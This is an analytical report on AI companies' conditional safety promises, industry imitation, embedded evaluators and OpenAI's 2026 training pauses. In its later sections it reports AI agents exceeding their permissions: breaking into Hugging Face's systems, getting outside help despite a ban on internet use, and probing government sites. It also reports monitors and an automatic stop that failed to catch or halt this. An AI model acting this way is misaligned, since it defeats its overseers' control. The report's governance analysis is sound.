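In the first scenario, Anthropic promises the kind of pause that would set it back least. If it is nine months ahead and counts a lead of more than three months as significant, it can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. But it does not define "significant" or "soon", so outsiders can't work out how long it would wait. The promise also stops binding Anthropic if a rival catches up, and a rival may hurry to do so once it learns that Anthropic has paused.

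The standard of evidence makes the first promise weaker than it looks. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, and other companies hold most of the relevant information. If it is unsure, it has no duty to delay. A more cautious promise would have required Anthropic to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close.

In the second scenario, one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If four of five competitors near the threshold can show that their AI is safe but the fifth cannot, Anthropic does not have to match the four. The promise is most useful when every competitor is already careful, because it would then stop Anthropic from being the exception.

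The third promise does not require a highly capable model, so it could apply at any time. Williams and Freund welcome it and encourage other companies to copy it. It is the easiest to satisfy, because Anthropic only has to try. The cost test is also open to dispute, because a safeguard that uses 5% of a company's computing power is a smaller burden for a rival with spare chips than for a company short of them.

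None of these promises applies when at least one close competitor cannot show that its AI is safe. Anthropic is then not clearly ahead, and its close competitors are not all careful, so it has no duty to delay. Anthropic's strongest promises, like OpenAI's assist clause, cover races less dangerous than one against a reckless competitor.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, and it now also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Rivals learn little from this, because Anthropic could strongly consider pausing and still decide not to.

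Some of Anthropic's plans for the automated R&D threshold do not depend on competitors. Anthropic intends to log all critical internal AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats, including threats from its own models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on how Claude behaves. These measures could make continued development safer, but none of them requires Anthropic to slow down.

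### Permission to do less

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, allowed the company to lower the safeguards it required for a kind of risk if another developer released a system that posed a high risk of that kind and lacked comparable safeguards.

OpenAI set several conditions. It had to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supported this claim.

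OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's escape clause of October 2024, which Anthropic could use when a competitor was merely on track to build something dangerous. OpenAI also set a minimum, though a low one, by requiring its safeguards to stay more protective than the competitor's. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet that requirement. Other companies with the same clause could then lower their safeguards too, until all of them were only slightly more protective than the worst company.

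The test of overall risk should prevent this, but each company would apply it to itself. If five companies each decide that relaxing adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, and that this is not a meaningful increase, together they add about five percentage points.

Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It could therefore hold back those safeguards if a rival failed to adopt similar ones, even if the rival had not released anything dangerous.

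In its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta defined danger partly by whether a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. If a competitor had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable the plan. Meta would then have no exception to announce, because it would not be relaxing a safeguard.

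Anthropic still allows itself a similar argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis. It can justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' systems pose unavoidable risks anyway. If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Google DeepMind and Meta required less disclosure of themselves in the passages above, but Anthropic can meet all these requirements without lowering the risk.

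### When one careless rival is enough

The assurance game in the first section had a single rival, and being careful was the company's better choice only if it thought that rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. Anthropic's second promise depends on what every competitor near the threshold does. It is much harder to be that confident that several rivals will all be careful.

Suppose one careless rival is enough to spoil joint restraint, and the company thinks each rival is 80% likely to be careful, independently of the others. With one rival, 80% is above the two-thirds chance the company needs to hold back. With two, the chance that both are careful is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which is too low. With four, it is 41%. So with two or more rivals the company will race, even though it thinks each of them is probably careful.

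Evidence about the rivals changes the result, but how much depends on which rival it concerns:

| What the company believes about its four rivals | Chance that all are careful | Is that above two thirds? |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 80% likely to be careful | 41% | No |
| Each is 90% likely | 66% | No, by about a point |
| Each is 91% likely | 69% | Yes |
| Two are certain and two are 80% likely | 64% | No |
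| Three are 95% likely and one is 60% likely | 51% | No |
| Three are certain and one is 60% likely | 60% | No |
| Three are 95% likely and one is 80% likely | 69% | Yes |

The last three rows show why evidence about the most doubtful company is more useful than evidence about the others. Even complete proof from the three trusted rivals is not enough if the fourth stays at 60%, while moderately good news about the fourth is enough without any further proof from the other three. Unfortunately, the least trusted company is often the least willing to let outsiders inspect it.

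The result also depends on how good the evidence about each rival is. Suppose there is an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that a rival is careful. If the rival publishes something that careful and careless companies are equally likely to publish, the odds stay the same. If it does something that a careful company is three times as likely to do as a careless one, such as admitting inspectors who can publish what they find, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. With four such rivals, the chance that all are careful is about 73%, which is high enough to make being careful worthwhile. If the evidence is only twice as likely to come from a careful company, the chance is 89% for each rival and 62% for all four, which is still too low.

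These figures assume that the rivals decide independently, which is probably wrong. A new law or a serious accident could push them all the same way. If all four always made the same choice, the chance that all were careful would be 80% instead of 41%. Upward promises are meant to link the rivals' choices in this way, but the link can also lead one company to be careless because another is.

One careless rival may also do less damage than the example assumes. If careful companies still earned 1 when somebody raced, as in the earlier variation on the payoffs, they would need only 50% confidence that all four rivals were careful, so each rival would have to be a little over 84% likely to be careful. Better defences against other companies' dangerous AI would therefore reduce the confidence companies need, even if they learned nothing more about who was careful.

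### Whether 2026 set off any of these promises

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic met, or came very close to meeting, half of the condition for its first scenario. In a filing for its stock market listing, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met" its threshold for automated R&D. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models.

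A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The difference matters for Appendix A, which requires a highly capable model that Anthropic has built or "will imminently develop". Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant or when it expected them.

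METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Because 1.97 is so close to two, whether they had crossed it depends heavily on how Anthropic estimates progress without AI, which nobody can observe.

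AP (2026) simplified the finding when it reported that an independent analysis had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic's threshold does not compare one year with the previous one. Some of the gain could have come from more chips and staff, and AI may already have been helping the year before.

The other condition in the first scenario does not seem to have been met. Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close. Anthropic also admitted in its filings that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards, and it is unlikely to be better at detecting one inside OpenAI or Google.

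Secrecy makes such evidence even harder to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. That reason is respectable, but if competitors protect their evidence in the same way, Anthropic could be well ahead without knowing it, and its promise to use the lead for safety would never take effect.

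The second scenario also looks unmet. It requires strong evidence about every competitor near the threshold, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. On public evidence, Anthropic therefore fell between the two scenarios. By its own account it had met the threshold, its competitors were probably close, and it could not count on all of them being safe. The appendix did not require Anthropic to delay, and the company wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications".

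The declaration still counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. A company determined to avoid the threshold could have pointed to Mythos 5.2 and waited, especially after tightening the definition in July. Karnofsky had argued that a company would report danger more readily if doing so did not force it to pause, and what happened in November fits that argument.

But the declaration may have done Anthropic little harm, because investors could see it as good news. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, finds that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Max Tegmark, chair of the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about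 uncontrollable AI in public while privately telling potential investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) notes that the claim about private conversations is Tegmark's own.

If Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly, the first promise would be hard to keep. Anthropic would have to delay the process it expects to win with, just when that process had put it ahead. Automated research could also lengthen its lead over time, so the first scenario may become more likely as Anthropic would have to give up more to keep the promise.

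No company appears to have said publicly that it was using a permission to do less. In version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI had promised to announce any use of its clause, so its silence is better evidence that it has not used the clause than silence from Google DeepMind or Meta is for theirs.

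### Honest promises and endless waiting

Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to be open than to make a promise it would not keep. Rivals have reason to agree, because if they plan around an unconditional promise to pause and the company rewrites it, they are worse off than if they had not expected a pause.

A company may also want to keep a promise to match careful rivals. In the first payoff table, a company with a careful rival earns 4 by being careful too and 3 by racing, so it would keep the promise without a penalty. If racing while the rival is careful earns 5 instead, the promise needs a penalty like any other. Such a promise is therefore most believable from a company that was already willing to cooperate and only lacked confidence that the others would.

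Anthropic hopes that promises that depend on competitors' behavior will help if other developers also care about safety and make an effort to show it. Its recommendations for the industry also offer a practical reward for joining a credible industry-wide safety regime. It recommends that a company at the automated R&D threshold protect its models against the strongest attackers outside that regime. Members would not have to treat one another as threats, so protection could become cheaper as more companies joined.

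The objection to these promises is that every company can wait for the others. Suppose two companies each promise to be careful once they have strong evidence that the other is. If both are racing today, neither has that evidence, so both can race for years without breaking their word. The promises would help companies that are already careful stay that way, but would do nothing to get racing companies to become careful.

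In 2026, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company also repeated its argument against pausing alone. OpenAI replied that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Each position is defensible, but if every company holds one of them and governments do not act, no company will slow down.

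A company can break the deadlock by taking a small step first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Such inspection requires a far smaller sacrifice than a pause and could give rivals better evidence, if the evaluators can publish enough of what they find. It also fits Jervis's advice to break a large bargain into small ones. If a small step reduces every payoff in proportion, the company still needs two-thirds confidence to take it, but it loses less if it is wrong and can see how rivals respond before risking more.

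The companies could also change what triggers their promises. Many treaties enter into force only after enough states have ratified them, so a state that signs first doesn't have to bear the burden alone. Similarly, an AI company could promise to adopt certain limits on 1 March if four named competitors had made the same promise by then. A company that sincerely wanted joint restraint would have little reason not to sign, because it would be bound only if all the others signed too. By contrast, Anthropic's second promise in Appendix A depends on evidence that competitors can already show their AI is safe, so even if they all signed an identical promise tomorrow, none of them would have to change anything.

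## The claim of a race to the top

If AI companies all wait for one another to slow down, they may never do so. Anthropic's leaders have long argued that one company can get its competitors to act by adopting a higher safety standard, which they will then feel they have to match. Anthropic's leaders call this a race to the top.

Amodei described how a race to the top is supposed to work in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Anthropic invested in interpretability before the research had any commercial use, and some people joined the company because of it. Amodei asked them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down, and he said those companies soon had interpretability teams too. He granted that Anthropic lost an advantage as a result and had to find something new to lead on. Anthropic similarly describes the RSP on its website as "a model for industry-wide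 safety standards".

If the claim is true, a race to the top avoids much of the problem of trust. In the assurance game, a rival will be careful only if it believes that Anthropic will be careful too. In a race to the top, the fear of losing recruits or customers to Anthropic is enough to make the rival careful, even if it doesn't believe Anthropic's promises.

### Copying a rival or answering the same pressure

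The argument has four steps, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

| Step | What would support it | What people could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| A company adopts a costly standard | It delays a product, spends heavily or turns away business because of the standard | A document describing what it already did |
| Staff, customers or regulators reward it | Recruits or customers give the standard as their reason | Customers choose the company because its models are better |
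| Rivals copy the standard | They act soon afterwards, adopt the same details or say they are following | Several companies respond to the same scandal or government request |
| Safety improves across the industry | Outside tests find rivals' models harder to misuse or steal | Every company publishes a similar document |

It is hard to establish that one company copied another. If two shopkeepers put umbrellas in their windows on the same morning, the second may have copied the first, or both may have seen the rain. If companies are copying a leader, they should follow it even when no government is asking them to, and reproduce some of its arbitrary choices along with the sensible ones. If they are responding to pressure, they should move together around deadlines and scandals, and their standards, including the leader's, should slip when attention moves elsewhere.

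Even a successful race to the top can spread only safety standards that cost a company less than it gains by matching the leader. Suppose looking as safe as the leader is worth $5 million to a rival. The rival would copy a safeguard that costs $2 million, because it would come out $3 million ahead, but not a pause that costs $50 million. The race therefore can't spread commitments to pause, slow down or stop competing, which this report is mostly about, unless the reward becomes much larger.

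The rival may also have a cheaper way to look safe. If a document that costs 0.1 earns it 4 of the 5, it ends up 3.9 ahead, compared with 3 from the real safeguard, so it will publish the document and skip the safeguard. If inspectors could tell the difference, so that the document alone earned only 1, the rival would be just 0.9 ahead and would do better to copy the safeguard. Without inspection, such documents would probably spread faster than real safeguards.

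### From one framework to twelve

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies used Anthropic's basic design. In its framework, OpenAI also said it would stop developing a model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards.

The details differed, and the leader, Anthropic, did not always have the strictest rule. Anthropic had promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, while OpenAI chose twofold and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold. If a model grew from 1 unit of effective compute to 64, OpenAI would have to test it six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

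The timing and shared design suggest imitation, but Anthropic wasn't the only source of the idea. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including any on "responsible capability scaling". ARC Evals, the research group that became METR, had advised Anthropic on the RSP, the first such policy, and was urging other developers to adopt their own.

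Governments had an even clearer role in what followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the days before it, which suggests they were responding to the deadline. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks.

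Anthropic seems to have supplied the template, and governments gave most of the later companies a reason to use it. Getting sixteen signatures in Seoul would probably have been harder if three leading companies had not already published frameworks, and several states have since based laws on such frameworks. That is real influence, but it differs from Amodei's story about interpretability, in which companies followed because they were losing recruits.

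### Whether strictness spread

The most demanding promise of all spread, on paper, in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. This is close to the promise to pause that Anthropic had originally made alone.

However, each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise by setting them high or moving them. The promise therefore constrains signatories little. For example, Anthropic removed its own promise to pause from the RSP in February 2026, but on a page it updated that July, it lists the RSP among the ways it is meeting its Seoul commitments.

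*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed evidence on how strict the frameworks are. It scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies said what level of capability would make them pause development, or put a number on how much risk they would accept.

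The same study calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks. If companies reliably copied one another's best ideas, they would all score close to that. The highest-scoring company was 17 points below it. Some practices may suit one company and not another, and a framework only describes what a company intends to do. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with a strong race to the top in the content of the frameworks.

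Escape clauses, which let a company do less, also spread fairly quickly. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind adopted a similar one in February 2025, and OpenAI did so that April. If a three-month gap is evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then gaps of four and six months are evidence that Google DeepMind and OpenAI copied its escape clause.

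A shared cause could also explain the spread of exceptions. All three companies could see that governments were not about to bind their competitors, and Karnofsky had publicly recommended escape clauses in 2024. But Anthropic can't claim credit for the spread of frameworks based on timing and resemblance, and then dismiss the same kind of evidence about exceptions.

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026, Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt its new Risk Reports and Roadmaps. They thought no other leading company at the time explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. If the others copy only the withdrawal, the industry will have followed its safety leader to lower standards.

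### How companies score on their promises

The White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, two months before the RSP, and from nine more over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

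The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero, so these figures measure disclosure better than they measure protection. But rivals have to be able to see a company's standard before it can start a race to the top.

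The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of outside experts gave eight companies US letter grades, where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1. Seven of the companies were also in the July edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 |
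| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 |

Anthropic led both times, but its two closest competitors narrowed the gap, OpenAI from 0.54 to 0.36 and Google DeepMind from 0.88 to 0.59. This is what a race to the top would look like. Meta and xAI barely moved, although they compete with Anthropic for many of the same engineers. Two Chinese companies, which have much less reason to worry about losing recruits to Anthropic, gained the most.

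None of this is strong evidence either way, because the indicators changed slightly between editions and five months is a short time. The experts also gave no company, including the leader, better than a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI.

### The promise of September 2026

The clearest test of the claim so far began in September 2026, when Amodei called on leading companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

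Altman was answering a specific proposal from a competitor, and no law required him to agree. His response is better evidence of imitation than anything in the history of the frameworks. But both companies were under pressure. OpenAI's came from its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had received a letter, addressed to Amodei and dated 2 September, in which the American congressman Greg Casar called its answers about its own security incidents insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs he had requested (Casar 2026).

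Both companies had worked with outside evaluators before. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal model and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies decided which of that information METR could publish.

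OpenAI had kept even tighter control in June. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a confidentiality agreement, mostly through the kind of remote access customers have. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published about the model, so METR could report a problem only if OpenAI allowed it.

### What Anthropic gave

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first partner on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture has the staff to do this on a large scale, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which makes it an odd choice as a watchdog. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or settled how to pay them.

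METR is a more convincing choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

The terms are close to what Amodei promised. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture.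 METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR had already been working inside Anthropic for a month, on an earlier project, when Amodei made his promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

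The access exposed Anthropic to unwelcome correction. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic also said in the private version of the same report that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read both versions and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. An insincere company would have good reason to avoid that kind of correction, so inviting it is stronger evidence of sincerity than publishing a framework.

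Access also creates a security risk, because every outsider with a company laptop gives attackers another way in. In 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

The public saw much less than METR did, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. That right is much broader than the categories announced in October, presumably because the project began before those terms existed. If so, the October terms will not be tested until a report written under them contains something Anthropic would like to remove.

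Anthropic also refused to give the unredacted version to a committee of the British parliament that had asked for it. In the company's reply of 4 December, White (2026), who heads its British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. The redactions were meant to keep information from other AI developers, but Anthropic most needs to reassure those same developers if it wants them to slow down. They have to rely on METR's judgement, which is still better evidence for them than Anthropic's word.

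### What OpenAI gave

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before anyone published them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

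Each group has a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.

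Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment, although Goodfire will publish some findings. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

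| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Models, records and documents selected for each task |
| Whom they can talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can remove from reports | Information in categories agreed in advance | Non-public information more generally |
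| Other limits on publication | No veto | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable to" an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another.

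These restrictions matter because an outsider often doesn't know what to ask for. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo with a concern, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing it in any depth. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Both rules could discourage employees from reporting something embarrassing.

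OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no settled standards and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce and OpenAI have already agreed on a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not worked out the details.

The pilot is also a clear improvement on June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI declined to show it, and will give its full report to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. Outsiders will therefore learn something from OpenAI's refusals if the assessors ask for enough.

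Mowshowitz concludes that people should welcome the programme and also say that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right. Altman got the benefit of matching Anthropic as soon as he made the promise, and OpenAI could decide later how much of it to deliver. What it has delivered falls between the document and the real safeguard in the earlier numerical example.

### Who else followed

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as signatories, and Anthropic says it signed too. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction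 to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

According to Anthropic, the signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise with an annual visit from an auditor who never talks to a researcher. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have allowed some outside scrutiny, since METR has run trial risk assessments with them as well as with OpenAI and Anthropic. But none of those three appears to have promised employee-like access by early December. OpenAI was the only company that had followed Anthropic's specific commitment by then, and it had done so only partly.

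The accord also makes OpenAI's motives harder to judge. When OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it presented them as a way to keep its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise, as Mowshowitz noticed. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic in September and the White House by November. If the accord was the reason, the pilot is evidence about the effect of government pressure, and a company that wanted to copy it could aim for the accord's lower standard.

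### Staying at the front

The main objection to the strategy is that Anthropic would be speeding up the race in order to make it safer. A company can lead on safety only if people pay attention to it, and Anthropic believes that this requires staying at the frontier. To stay there, it has to build ever more capable models, which pushes its competitors to hurry.

Suppose that without Anthropic, the other companies would build dangerously powerful AI in ten years, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that each year of lost preparation adds 3 percentage points. If competition from Anthropic brings that date forward by two years, the chance rises to 36%, and Anthropic's example would have to reduce the risk by a sixth just to bring it back to 30%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the spread of similar documents would not be enough to offset an increase of that size.

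Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than developers who care less. It calls this a bet. It can point to 2022, when it held Claude back and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. It also argues that if it paused alone, falling behind would weaken its influence and its safety research.

The reply was stronger when Anthropic was behind, because a company in third place can fairly say that others would soon have built whatever it builds. By late 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front and speeding up. Other developers now have to keep up with it, so it can no longer treat the pace of the race as set by others.

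It is also unclear whether influence requires being first. The RSP became the template for the industry when Anthropic still appeared to trail OpenAI. A company probably needs to be fairly close to the front, since nobody would have copied a framework from a laboratory with no dangerous models to protect. But if Anthropic could set the standard from second or third place in 2023, it needs a better argument for why it has to lead now.

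METR has had a good deal of influence without building frontier models. It helped develop the idea behind the frameworks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now let it inspect their work. But it needed a company with models worth inspecting to offer employee-like access first, and Anthropic did.

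## OpenAI's training pauses and the 2026 calls to slow down

Less than six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI paused some of its own training for safety reasons. This was the first time it had done so, according to Fortune (2026), and it paused training again in September 2026. That autumn, the heads of several leading companies said the whole industry should slow down. OpenAI's pauses held up its own training whatever its rivals did, but most of the calls to slow down would require nothing of the people who made them unless others acted too.

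### The first pause

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI cut off its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement from 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI did not say it had stopped pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. By 18 August it was doing smaller training runs to see how its models behaved, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It gave no date for starting that run and said only that it first wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

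A second problem overlapped with the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the July incident, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported that OpenAI had halted some internal work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

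According to Fortune, OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing a model's development at the Critical level so that it had time to work out further safeguards. OpenAI could have carried on because the evidence about Astra was preliminary, but it paused some development anyway. Anthropic had also acted on uncertain evidence with Opus 4 in 2025, but OpenAI's promise required it to stop work as well as add protections. This is the clearest case of a company stopping some development because it had promised to.

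But OpenAI also decided when the safeguards were good enough. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after halting work on it. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the first model OpenAI had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk.

In the August statement, OpenAI also said that in future emergencies, staff were expected to pause an activity if its monitors raised a top-priority alert and staff could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is also a conditional commitment, though a small one that OpenAI made mostly to itself.

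### The second pause

The rule required OpenAI to act on 20 September, and OpenAI missed the deadline. An agent in training, which was not allowed to use the live internet, found a way to get outside help with a task. 罗 (2026) writes in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary in the Beijing News, that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes. The training run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, the team was confused about whether to pause it, and two and a half hours passed before someone shut it down. OpenAI later found earlier attempts that its monitors had not flagged properly.

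On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Within hours it announced another pause, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. This pause was broader than the first. 罗 writes that it covered training and evaluating OpenAI's latest models, and any use of them with tools. There is no sign that OpenAI stopped selling the models it had already released.

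OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Outsiders couldn't have told from that condition when training should restart, because it depends on OpenAI's confidence and doesn't specify the safeguards.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced a restart date. By 22 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and had a stronger model in-house, so training had almost certainly restarted well before then.

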